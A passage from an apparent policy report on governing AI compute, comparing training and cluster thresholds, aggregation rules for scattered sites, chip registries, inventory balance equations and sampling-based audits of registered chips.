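| Aguirre | Licence above 10²⁵, banned above 10²⁷ | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, banned above 10²⁰ | 1,000 and 100,000 | 290 days for either pair |
| Former US order | Reported above 10²⁶ | Reported above 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 | 29 days |

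The last column compares each proposal's cluster limit with its training limit, licence with licence and ban with ban, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. This tests whether the two limits are consistent. If a cluster just under the cluster limit can exceed the training limit within the longest useful run, the cluster limit fails to cover some machines capable of the training that the proposal restricts.

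Miotti's limits pass this test by a wide margin. Aguirre's are adequate at today's pace of progress but would fail if progress slowed enough for a 740-day run to make sense. Under the former US order, a cluster just below the reporting line could have finished a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month. Developers also had to report such runs, but the cluster reports gave the government little independent way to notice if one didn't. Scher's figure of five years seems safe only under the draft's less demanding assumptions. Under its more demanding ones, a single cluster used alone would take two years, about the same as Rahman's 740 days.

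Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models below it to be harmless with current algorithms and want to leave room for algorithms to improve. Several models that anyone can download exceed it, including DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Governments couldn't recall the ones developers had released, so the draft instead bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any existing model.

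### Chips, clusters and owners

A threshold can apply to a single chip, to a cluster, or to everything one party controls. US export controls apply to single chips and restrict those above a certain performance level. A manufacturer can tell at the factory whether the rule covers a chip, regardless of who buys it later. But buyers can get around the limit by combining many slower chips. Ansari notes that export controls assume some way of preventing this, though the controls don't provide one.

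Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips. They would cover any set of chips that could train or run AI models and whose combined capacity exceeds the limit. This fits the rule's purpose better, because a training run needs a cluster, and it exempts laboratories that own only a few fast chips. But a cluster is easier to alter than a chip. Its owner can add, remove or rewire servers, so an inspector's finding may be out of date within weeks. The draft partly addresses this by asking governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent, so that they notice when someone is assembling a new cluster.

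The cluster limits in the table leave out a third possibility, a threshold per owner. A company could keep 16 H100s in each of 40 offices without any office exceeding Scher's limit of 16. Together, the 640 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under seven weeks if the distance between offices did not slow them down. A per-owner threshold would cover all 640.

A per-owner threshold can also miss a developer that rents every chip it uses, so it should cover whoever controls the use of the chips, whether that party bought them or rents them. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. Ansari describes a proposal for them to total each customer's use and raise a warning when it passes a set fraction of a training limit, without looking at the customer's code or data. The providers would have to share their totals, because a customer could stay below the warning level at each one by dividing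 the work among several.

These methods can be combined. A registry can record individual chips, since each has a maker and a serial number, while the duty to install meters applies to clusters. Adding up the chips under one party's control then helps check whether that party has kept many clusters just small enough to avoid the duty.

### Adding up separate sites

Any rule about clusters needs an aggregation rule, which determines when separate machines count as one. In Scher's draft, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building therefore exceed the limit, with 24 chips in total, whether or not a cable connects them. The draft also bars governments from letting owners stay below the limit by scattering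 chips or rotating them among sites.

The threshold of 25 gigabits a second is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so two households with gaming computers don't count as a cluster just because they are online. The former US order set its threshold at 100 gigabits, according to Ansari. Rahman gives 300 gigabits for the order together with the proposed regulation meant to implement it. Such thresholds made sense when large training runs needed fast links throughout.

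For scattered sites, the most important test is whether the chips work together, and it is also the hardest to apply. An inspector can see where chips are and measure a cable's capacity, but to establish that two buildings are sharing a job, the inspector has to know what each is computing. Meters provide that information, but it is missing for exempt sites.

A rule based on common control avoids the difficulty by adding up all the chips that one party owns, rents or directs, including those of subsidiaries and contractors, whatever the chips are doing at the time. Financial regulators face a similar problem when customers split a large payment into pieces too small to report, a practice called structuring. Kryś, Sharma and Egan apply the term to computing in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Rahman points out that money-laundering investigators do detect structured payments,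 and suggests governments could audit organisations' hardware purchases in the same way.

Counting all chips under common control would cover many harmless owners. A university with one eight-chip H100 server in each of 20 departments has 160 H100-equivalents, ten times Scher's cluster limit, although the departments may never have worked together. A rule-maker could set a higher limit for an owner's total than for a single cluster, because scattered chips train large models less efficiently. Based on the first table, if the training limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and a run might stay hidden for a year, the total should not exceed about 80 H100-equivalents without some kind of check. That check could be lighter than metering, such as requiring the university to list its servers and name someone responsible for each.

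### Training across scattered clusters

Aggregation matters because developers can train large models across more than one building. Newer methods do this without fast links between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its share of the data for many steps before the sites average their results. Kryś and colleagues report that such methods can cut traffic between sites by up to a factor of 500. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the work.

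Kryś and colleagues distinguish two uses of these methods that policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant clusters. OpenAI and Google have done this with ordinary large data centres, partly because no single site could supply enough electricity. In decentralised training, many volunteers or small firms contribute chips without a central coordinator. No project was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote, but several start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents.

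A threshold that counts chips under common control can miss computing pooled from many owners. If thousands of contributors each own two or three chips, there may be no owner above any limit. How much computing could be pooled this way is uncertain. At its peak, the volunteer computing project Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs and passed 10¹⁸ operations per second. That is nominally the speed of 1,000 H100s, but Kryś and colleagues caution that the figure doesn't carry over directly to AI training, which is a very different kind of work.

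In Rahman's simulation, clusters below the proposed thresholds could jointly exceed the training limits. A rule-maker applying the coverage equation therefore cannot judge exempt chips one cluster at a time. The quantity of chips remains just as important. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new methods change how developers can arrange their hardware without reducing the amount they need. Scattered training needs more hardware for the same result because some of the work is wasted. Rahman concludes that a registry covering most of the world's chips would be especially effective against scattered training.

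### Covering memory as well as speed

Rahman also proposes changing the threshold to cover any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing speed or accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. The memory limit would be 1,280 gigabytes, based on 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

Limiting memory as well as speed matters because chips differ in how much memory they have relative to their speed. A cluster can stay under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents and still have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. Memory determines how large a model one site can hold, which matters most when the links between sites are slow. Rahman estimates that an unregistered site could train a model of up to 240 billion parameters under a limit on speed alone, but only up to about 91 billion if memory is also limited.

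A violator who wanted a more capable model would then have two poor options. One is to train a small model on far more data than is efficient, which yields a worse model for the same number of operations. The other is to divide a larger model among several sites, which must exchange intermediate results over slow connections, and compressing those results reduces accuracy. By Rahman's estimate, reaching the same model quality would take about five times as many sites, and the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP model would rise by roughly 50%.

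A 50% increase in cost would not stop a rich developer, let alone a government. The increase in the number of sites probably matters more. Each site needs premises, equipment and people to maintain it, so having five times as many gives investigators many more chances to find a supplier's record or an employee willing to talk. Rahman accepts that the measure makes evasion expensive rather than impossible, and rates its effectiveness as medium against both states and other violators.

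Al Ramiah and colleagues considered memory as a secondary measure. They thought memory speed and the links between chips were too complex and variable for a clear trigger, though useful in a closer investigation. Memory capacity is simpler because it is a fixed number of gigabytes that a regulator can read from a data sheet and add up. Rahman describes Scher's draft agreement as counting speed alone, but its current text contains the 1,280-gigabyte limit.

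Rahman expects the burden on everyone else to be low. Research workstations with four to eight GPUs fall below the 1,280-gigabyte limit, as do standard eight-chip H100 servers, which have 640 gigabytes, and rendering farms, whose graphics cards use a different type of memory. But Rahman also writes that only clusters with at least 4,000 gigabytes would have to register, which is inconsistent with that limit. Nvidia's GH200 has up to 144 gigabytes, so nine of them would exceed 1,280, whereas a limit on speed would allow 16. More owners would therefore have to register than the 4,000-gigabyte figure implies, though the equipment involved would still be specialised and expensive.

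The estimates of the limit's effect are also less certain than their precision suggests. Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published run using this family of methods, Covenant-72B, trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters and used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of Scher's limit. It went better than the simulator originally predicted, which suggests that some of Rahman's assumptions about scattered training were too pessimistic.

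Other assumptions favour the violator. In the simulation, the violator has enough good data never to repeat any, can keep going for two years, and never waits for a slow or broken site. The formula Rahman uses to compare models of different sizes could skew the result in either direction, because researchers fitted it to training runs of up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the scale in question. The fivefold increase in sites depends on that comparison, so the direction of the increase is more reliable than its size. Rahman considers the general finding about jointly exceeding training limits robust, but the exact values above 10²⁶ FLOP substantially uncertain.

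If the memory limit proved too weak, the next step would be to lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists this as a possible response and warns that it would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

### Why thresholds move down

A low threshold leaves fewer gaps but covers more people. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents partly because that much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than nearly all hobbyists could afford. They also set the threshold for training approval at 10²² FLOP so that nobody would cross it by accident, since 16 H100s would have to run continuously for a week to reach it. They say the cluster limit might have to fall to eight, but they chose not to start lower because small clusters are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten add that enforcement becomes more expensive as thresholds fall, because more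 parties can break the rule.

Governments could phase in a low threshold. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, that owners might have ten days to declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000, with later deadlines for smaller ones. Inspectors would then gain experience with large sites before moving on to small ones. But the delay would also give a dishonest state more time to hide chips.

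Any fixed limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep covering the same capability, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about five after one year and below one after three. A limit of 1,000 would reach one after about six years. Barnett reports estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and at the upper end the limit of 1,000 would reach one in under two years.

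Cheaper chips compound the effect. If computing per dollar keeps growing 1.37-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, a capability that required $500,000 of hardware in 2025 would require only about $7,000 of hardware in 2028, which many private individuals could afford.

A fixed threshold therefore goes out of date, and somebody has to revise it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would give the task to a panel of experts with the power to act quickly. The panel would test models on a broad set of tasks and lower the threshold whenever a model matched earlier performance with less computing. It would also need to leave a large safety margin, because such tests are imprecise. In Scher's draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold at once if delay would endanger security. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it, and either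 the United States or China could veto approval, even if the old threshold was becoming obsolete.

### The objection that the rule would cover all computing

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects that controlling AI in this way leads to controlling all computing. The arithmetic above lends his objection considerable support, because a threshold lowered to keep covering a fixed capability would come to include company servers and university laboratories, and then home computers. Scher and colleagues accept that this would happen if algorithms kept improving. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and say that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

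Their main reply is that governments should stop the threshold from falling. The draft agreement restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that undermines verification, so that a limit of 16 H100-equivalents could remain adequate for much longer. This would avoid controls on home computers by controlling researchers instead. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think the restrictions could be narrow, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but inspectors would still have to interview scientists about their work. Someone who objects to Mueller's endpoint because of the power it gives the state might not consider this an improvement.

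The draft also limits its own reach. Training below 10²² FLOP needs no approval, and the technical body could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Owners would keep their chips, although some would have to move small clusters into a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues answer the broader charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Only readers who already think superintelligence is likely and close will find that argument persuasive.

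Barnett accepts that the policy should be considered lost if one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model, because regulating computing power would probably no longer be feasible. On this view, the rule is meant to gain time, and governments would not be committed to lowering the threshold indefinitely. Barnett, Rahman and Scher all work at MIRI, so their agreement on this general approach is not independent support for it.

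Governments that want only to monitor the frontier, the more modest aim that Baker and colleagues think verification could serve, can instead raise their threshold as the leading developers' training runs grow. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European Union's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP for this kind of reason. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay in the lead, since they can adopt any method that helps small developers and still have far more chips. A rule for the frontier could therefore continue to apply to large clusters without covering home computers.

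The drawback is that older capabilities spread without supervision, and society has to defend itself against their misuse. Kryś and colleagues think government intervention may be unnecessary if scattered training lags far behind the frontier and defences improve fast enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences will always keep up, citing biological weapons as a field where attack may be far cheaper than protection.

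Barnett's analysis adds a reason why Mueller's concern might favour an early limit. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model existed, governments that wanted to contain it would have to supervise every machine capable of running it, including many that no training threshold would have covered.

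## Building an inventory of AI chips

A limit on unaccounted chips is of little use without a list of existing chips and who holds them. Manufacturers and cloud companies have much of this information, but no authority appears to have compiled it globally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to detect, and finding one achieves little if developers can train a model across many. Chips are easier to track because they come from a narrow supply chain. The method is to locate them at one point in time and monitor them from then on, so an inventory needs a starting count and a record of every later change.

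Guarantee processors are small processors added to AI chips that can prove what a chip has done or make it refuse forbidden work. According to *Part III* of a series on these devices (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), they would make a registry unnecessary, but only if nobody could tamper with them, they blocked every violation, and nobody worried about chips without them. Aarne and Petrie think these conditions are very unlikely to all be met in the years when governments first come to rely on the technology.

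### What the registry records

Each entry begins with an identifier unique to one chip, and its usefulness depends on which part of the hardware carries it. An H100 consists of a die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, packaged with stacks of memory. The manufacturer mounts the package on a board, and the board goes into a server. A serial number on the server or board is easy to read, but a technician can move boards between servers, and a workshop can move a package to a new board. An identifier burned into the die stays with it through these moves, but an inspector has to connect the chip to a reader to see it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists the permanence of this identifier among the priorities for chip security.

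A number is also easy to copy. A chip can instead hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign each request from the verifier. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. A stolen key would also let another device impersonate the chip. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, mention the physically unclonable function, a fingerprint based on tiny manufacturing irregularities. They regard it as an open question how to add an identifier cheaply without harming the chip.

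Registration should take place at the factory rather than at the first sale, because some companies never sell the chips they design. Google and Amazon install large numbers of their own chips in their data centres, and a registry of sales would miss them. In Shavit's design, the record starts earlier, with the wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many dies at once. Other plants then cut up the wafers and package the dies. There are more of these plants than there are advanced chip factories, so each shipment between them has to be secure and verifiable. If anything disappears on the way, the most recent holder is responsible. When the chip reaches its final owner, the directory lists the owner's name beside the chip's identifier.

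From then on, the registry depends on reports of changes. Sastry and colleagues suggest that producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a ledger. It would be safer to require a report from the buyer as well. Otherwise a dishonest seller could name a buyer who never received the chips, and responsibility would pass to a company that may exist only on paper.

Many companies keep their chips in somebody else's building, so each inventory entry needs separate fields for the chip's owner, the party holding it and the site. The verifier would still need the cloud company's billing records to learn who is using a rented chip.

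Repairs can look like diversion. A faulty chip sent for repair may return weeks later under the same identifier, or the manufacturer may keep it and send a different chip. The owner has to report that the chip has left and, later, that it has returned or been replaced.

A chip's last entry in the inventory records its destruction, and proposals differ on what counts as proof. In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald would require owners to report chips they resell, destroy or lose. Aarne and Petrie want failed chips that carry a guarantee processor to be disposed of verifiably, for example at a trusted facility that destroys them. Requiring only a report is cheaper, but the verifier must then trust the owner, who has the most to gain from a false report.

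### Who keeps the registry

The leading designs agree on most of these entries but disagree about who should keep the registry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a registry run by the United States and its allies as part of a non-proliferation agreement for chips. Fist and Grunewald would give the job to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

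| Design | Keeper | What it records | Who answers for missing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Probably an international consortium of governments | Identifier and owner of each data-centre AI chip, with updates on resale and damage | The latest holder |
| CNAS | BIS | Owners of exported chips, with reports of resale, destruction and loss | The owner, and possibly earlier owners |
| Sastry and colleagues | International, but no named keeper | Transfers of new cutting-edge AI chips | Whoever an audit of the ledger finds liable |
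| Belfield | The United States and its allies | Transfers and ownership from fabrication to destruction | The latest holder |
| Aarne and Petrie | An international body | AI chips with and without guarantee processors, data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking equipment | The registered owner |

The BIS registry would be the quickest to set up. CNAS suggests attaching a reporting requirement to export licences that officials would normally approve, and estimates that a pilot, including some inspections, could cost less than $1 million. The registry would list only exported chips, which is enough for catching smugglers, but a rule on AI training would also have to cover chips that never leave the United States.

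Chips are also harder to track in a national registry once they are abroad. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a study the research group Convergence Analysis wrote before the 2024 US election, found clear American precedents for making domestic companies report transfers of military goods, but none for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves. The United States could try to require such reports by expanding its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends export controls to certain foreign goods made with American technology, and threatening to cut off companies that refused. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object strongly.

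Belfield's version would ease that problem by including the allies. At a minimum, it needs reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Identifiers for individual chips could be added later. However, Belfield doubts that China would join the accompanying international agency. An allied registry could cover almost all chips made in allied countries but none of Huawei's production.

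Only an international registry could in principle list both. Aarne and Petrie's proposed registry goes furthest, because its inspectors would also check that factories were not making unregistered chips and that chipmaking machines were still where their owners had registered them. However, rival states would have to agree on who would run the registry and give that body sensitive information. A possible compromise is for each government to keep its own registry and report to an international body, as states do with the IAEA.

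### Counting chips at the factory

Whoever keeps the registry should start counting at the point in the supply chain where the fewest companies can hide something. Belfield notes that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that restricts exports of nuclear technology, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

Three of these steps are especially useful for counting chips. A few factories make advanced logic, the dies that do the calculations. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the die. Packaging plants, above all TSMC's, then join the two.

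Shavit thinks it may be fairly easy to count the cutting-edge AI chips the world produces. In 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or less, the level that efficient training requires. Governments could monitor key machines by video and notice new factories by tracking deliveries of lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto wafers. Sastry and colleagues think factories are unlikely to under-report their output to make "ghost chips". If they did, instruments on the production line or unexplained purchases of materials could reveal it.

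A count of wafers is still not a count of AI chips. Belfield cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips, so the same kind of factory also makes processors for phones and laptops. The verifier has to know which design is on each wafer and how many of its dies work. Memory is a more specific sign, because few products other than AI chips use high-bandwidth memory. An 80-gigabyte H100 has five active stacks and a B200 has eight, which allows a cross-check:

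**possible undeclared chips = (stacks made − stacks in declared chips − scrapped stacks − stacks in storage) ÷ stacks per chip**

Suppose memory makers ship 5.3 million stacks for H100s in a year, and the chipmaker declares one million H100s. Each H100 contains five stacks, so the declared chips account for 5 million. The packaging plant reports that it ruined 106,000 stacks, 2% of those delivered, and inspectors find 94,000 in storage. That leaves 100,000 stacks unexplained, enough for 20,000 undeclared H100s.

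The gap could also have an innocent explanation, because the plant would show the same gap if it had actually ruined 4% of its stacks and kept poor records. Component counts can therefore reveal large undeclared production, but to find a few thousand chips, the verifier would have to count scrap as carefully as finished goods.

The method's main strength is that its figures come from separate companies. To hide 20,000 chips, a packaging plant in Taiwan would need its false records to match those of memory makers in South Korea or the United States. The check would be weakest for a state that controlled all three steps within its borders, because it could falsify all the records.

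### A baseline for chips already sold

Factory monitoring misses chips made before it began. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to even locate many of them. The stock has since grown to many millions.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records and any registries governments already have. They think it could reach very high coverage relatively easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips in large data centres, and export controls already require them to keep records. Declarations from the five largest owners would cover 71% of the world's AI computing, but collecting them from the many smaller owners would take much longer.

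Public estimates are too rough to serve as the starting count. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia doesn't consistently report sales by model, and Amazon's chips are even harder to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that two data centres built for the AI developer Anthropic had 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in January 2026, perhaps half of all those deployed. The total would be 3.25 million if the true share were 40%, but about 2.2 million if it were 60%. A government that could order Amazon and its suppliers to hand over production records could largely avoid relying on such estimates.

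Nvidia's shipping records would be much better than estimates, but they often trace chips only as far as the company that built the server. A verifier would also need that company's sales records and declarations from the final owners. Matching sales records to declarations by chip identifier would sort the chips into four groups: those with both a sale and a declared owner, those with a sale but no declared owner, those with a declared owner but no sale, and those that two parties claim. The last two groups may point to unregistered production or copied identifiers.

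All of these lists have to refer to the same day. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put world capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI later estimated about 20 million for the end of 2025. Part of the gap may come from different cut-off dates. If the stock grows by 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as recent trends imply, it gains about 90,000 a day, and two companies that used dates a week apart could disagree by more than 600,000.

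Aarne and Petrie would set a fairly low threshold for registration, lower than a rule-maker might choose for metering. Registration is cheap, and it makes closer supervision possible later if small clusters turn out to be more dangerous than expected. They accept that no census could prove that a government has no secret data centres, particularly if it can press companies to falsify their records. They hope the chips a census misses will be few enough to be comparable to other marginal sources of compute, such as consumer GPUs, but they give no figure.

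### Amnesties and missing chips

Some owners will have reasons not to report their chips. They may have bought smuggled chips, or resold chips in breach of a contract. An amnesty would give them a limited period to register without punishment.

Suppose a company has 100 smuggled chips worth $3 million. If the authorities confiscate any chips it declares, declaring them costs the company $3 million. Not declaring them carries, say, a 10% chance of losing the chips and paying a $10 million fine, for an expected cost of $1.3 million, so the company stays silent. If it could keep the chips by paying $150,000 for registration and meters, it would be better off declaring them.

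An amnesty could reward smugglers and encourage buyers to expect another one. Governments can limit this by covering only chips bought before they announced the amnesty and raising the penalties afterwards. They also have to decide how to treat suppliers. An identifier can lead investigators back to the original sale, so a Chinese company that owns its chips legally under Chinese law might still refuse to register them to protect the dealer. An amnesty from Beijing would not remove that worry if American prosecutors could read the registry.

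If a chip is still missing after the deadline, Shavit and Belfield place responsibility and the burden of proof on its latest holder, which gives each company a reason to check its customers. Shavit would add an investigation if one owner reports losing many chips. CNAS would also allow BIS to investigate earlier owners, visit the owner's premises, and temporarily ban an owner that might be planning to buy more chips.

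Putting the burden of proof on the owner is reasonable for new chips, because buyers know the rules when they buy. It is harsher for a company that sold some A100s in 2022, had no duty to record the buyer, and now cannot find the invoice. For chips sold before records were required, a regulator could accept weaker evidence, such as a bank payment or a recycler's receipt, and put the full burden on the owner only when the number of missing chips is large enough to matter.

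A court may reasonably presume that a company lost its chips innocently, but the verifier should keep counting those chips as unaccounted for because they may still work.

### The balance equation

With a baseline in place, the verifier can check the registry from one period to the next. Nuclear inspectors do this for uranium and plutonium by drawing up a balance for a defined area, and they call the remainder material unaccounted for. The equivalent for chips is:

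**opening stock + production + imports − exports − verified destruction − closing count = unaccounted stock**

The closing count includes every chip the verifier can locate, whether it is metered, exempt or switched off. Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out once shipments in transit have arrived. For a single country, trading partners' customs records provide another check, as they did for Malaysian servers.

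A hypothetical country makes no AI chips. It begins the year with 500,000, imports 200,000 and exports 30,000. Owners prove that they destroyed 15,000, and the closing count finds 640,000. That leaves 500,000 + 200,000 − 30,000 − 15,000 − 640,000 = 15,000 chips unaccounted for. Even if 10,000 of them failed and went to scrap dealers without a certificate, the other 5,000 would still be more than the 3,200 H100s that could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

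The verifier should draw up a separate balance for each chip model and convert to H100-equivalents only at the end. Otherwise a surplus of 2,500 H100s, perhaps due to double counting, could hide the loss of 1,000 B200s. A negative balance is also a warning, since it means the opening count was too low or somebody produced or imported chips without reporting them.

Suppose the world has 20.2 million AI chips, each equivalent to an H100. A cluster of 10,000 chips would be only about 0.05% of the total, so a registry that covers 99% of the chips could still miss enough of them (202,000) to fill 20 such clusters.

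| Chips missing | Share of 20.2 million | Coverage required to leave no more than this | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP if one party holds them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202,000 | 1% | 99% | 1.5 days |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 99.95% | 29 days |
| 3,200 | 0.016% | 99.984% | 90 days |
| 800 | 0.004% | 99.996% | 1 year |

Subtracting the registered chips from an estimated total is far too imprecise to reveal a cluster of 10,000 chips. A list of identifiers can be more useful because it shows which chips are missing and who had them last. If 202,000 missing chips belonged to 50,000 owners with about four each, most of the explanations would probably be ordinary. But if 10,000 missing chips had passed through the same reseller in one spring, the verifier could start by investigating that reseller. Inspectors would still have to check samples of the registered chips, because the inventory could balance even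 if some entries were false.

### Counting errors and failed chips

Honest errors will produce some of the imbalance. Suppose 1,000 data centres each miscount by about 10 chips. If the errors are random, some too high and some too low, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about 316 (10 × √1,000). If every site errs in the same direction, the total is wrong by about 10,000.

An accurate inventory depends more on shared definitions than on careful data entry. A B200 contains two large dies in one package, so if some owners count packages while others count dies, the result could be wrong by a factor of two. Owners could also miscount by assuming that every eight-chip server still has all eight chips. Matching identifiers would expose most of these mistakes, and a regulator could correct them without treating each one as a violation.

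Failed chips are a bigger problem because there are so many of them and the failure rate is uncertain. The specification of Nvidia's A100 implies that 0.92% fail each year, but specifications can be optimistic. CNAS cites a study of an older supercomputer, Titan, in which about 28% of GPUs failed each year, roughly five times the rate their specification implied. Applying the same correction to the A100 gives an annual failure rate of about 5%.

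At a 5% annual failure rate, a stock of 20.2 million chips would have about a million failures a year. Technicians can repair some of these chips, so fewer would leave the stock permanently. If owners falsely reported one working chip as scrap for every 100 failures, about 10,000 working chips a year would be removed from the registry with paperwork that looked valid.

Aarne and Petrie's trusted destruction facility would prevent this for the chips that reached it. Manufacturers could also confirm which faulty chips customers had returned under warranty. For the rest, the verifier could compare failure rates among owners that run the same chip model under similar conditions. If most owners lose 5% of their chips a year and one company with 100,000 chips reports 8%, it has about 3,000 more failures than expected. The company may have a cooling problem, but the gap is large enough to justify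 asking to see the broken chips.

### Privacy and commercial secrets

A chip registry would give governments detailed records of who owns an important resource. Sastry and colleagues ask how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse it, and think designers should answer such questions before anyone sets one up. They also point out that governments already record border crossings and many payments. American businesses, for instance, must report cash receipts above $10,000.

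Proposals usually answer the privacy objection by exempting ordinary people. Shavit's system covers only data-centre chips, because policing personal computers would be ethically unacceptable. Shavit would also consider exempting individuals who buy data-centre chips, if they remain a small part of the market. CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer from inspection, on a similar condition. Exempting these purchases from registration would be riskier, because someone could acquire 3,200 unregistered chips through 400 purchases of eight. A registry could leave small buyers' names with the seller and let officials see them only when several purchases appeared to be connected. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer GPUs altogether, though distributors might have to show that a random sample of them had gone to ordinary customers.

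Companies have different worries. The number of chips a developer has ordered can show competitors what it is planning, and the location of a cluster is useful to a spy or saboteur. Sastry and colleagues warn that reports on training runs would also attract spies and could leak when officials moved to jobs in industry. These objections have political weight. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets.

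Governments could reduce the danger by sharing less. Belfield suggests that allies exchange limited, aggregated information about data centres. Each country could keep the full entries and give its partners only totals, but then the partners could not check the entries behind those totals.

Cryptography could partly protect the confidentiality of a chip registry. Shavit proposes that developers hand over hashes of their training records instead of the records themselves. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. In a registry, an owner would submit a hash of each entry on the baseline date and later reveal only the entries that inspectors selected, which would have to match their hashes. The owner would need to include a secret random number in each entry, because otherwise a rival could identify the chips by hashing every likely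 serial number until the codes matched. The secret numbers would also stop the verifier from comparing the owner's list directly with the manufacturer's, so someone both sides trusted would have to do the matching.

None of these measures addresses the fear that a registry will lead to stricter controls. Convergence Analysis notes that registration restricts nothing by itself but makes later limits on computing power easier to impose. Aarne and Petrie count this as an advantage, but a company that distrusts its government may see it as the best reason not to register. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal safeguards and periodic reviews of which technologies should remain controlled. Those reviews could remove old chips from the registry once an owner could no longer gather enough of them to cross the training limit.

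## Auditing the inventory

The totals in a chip registry can add up even when the registry is wrong, because an owner may still list chips that left the building months ago. Inspectors have to compare the registry with the hardware to find such entries. They can't examine 20 million chips, so they have to check a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest.

### How many chips to check

Suppose a fraction f of the listed chips are missing. If an inspector picks one entry at random, the chance of finding that chip in its place is 1 − f. If the inspector makes n independent picks, the chance that all n chips are in place is 1 − f multiplied by itself n times. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

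**P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

Solving for n gives the number of checks needed for a chosen level of confidence:

**n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)**

If 1% of the listed chips are missing, 299 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.05% are missing, the same chance requires about 5,990 checks. When the missing fraction f is small, the number of checks needed for 95% confidence is about 3/f. The table applies the formula to a stock of 20.2 million chips, again treating each as one H100.

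| Listed chips that are missing | Share of the stock | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 202,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 10,100 | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 3,200 | 0.016% | 18,900 |
| 800 | 0.004% | 75,600 |

Even the last row requires inspectors to examine fewer than one chip in 260. The length of the list hardly matters unless the list is short. Inspectors who never check the same chip twice then do slightly better than the formula predicts. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), a paper on auditing confidential records, gives the exact version:

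**P = 1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)**

Here N is the number of listed items, k is the number of bad ones, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 10 chips are missing from a list of 1,000, 299 checks have a 97% chance of finding at least one, rather than 95%. The same paper shows why sampling detects large violations better than small ones. If an audit has a 10% chance of selecting each item, it will almost certainly select at least one of 50 bad items, but it will miss a single bad item 90% of the time.

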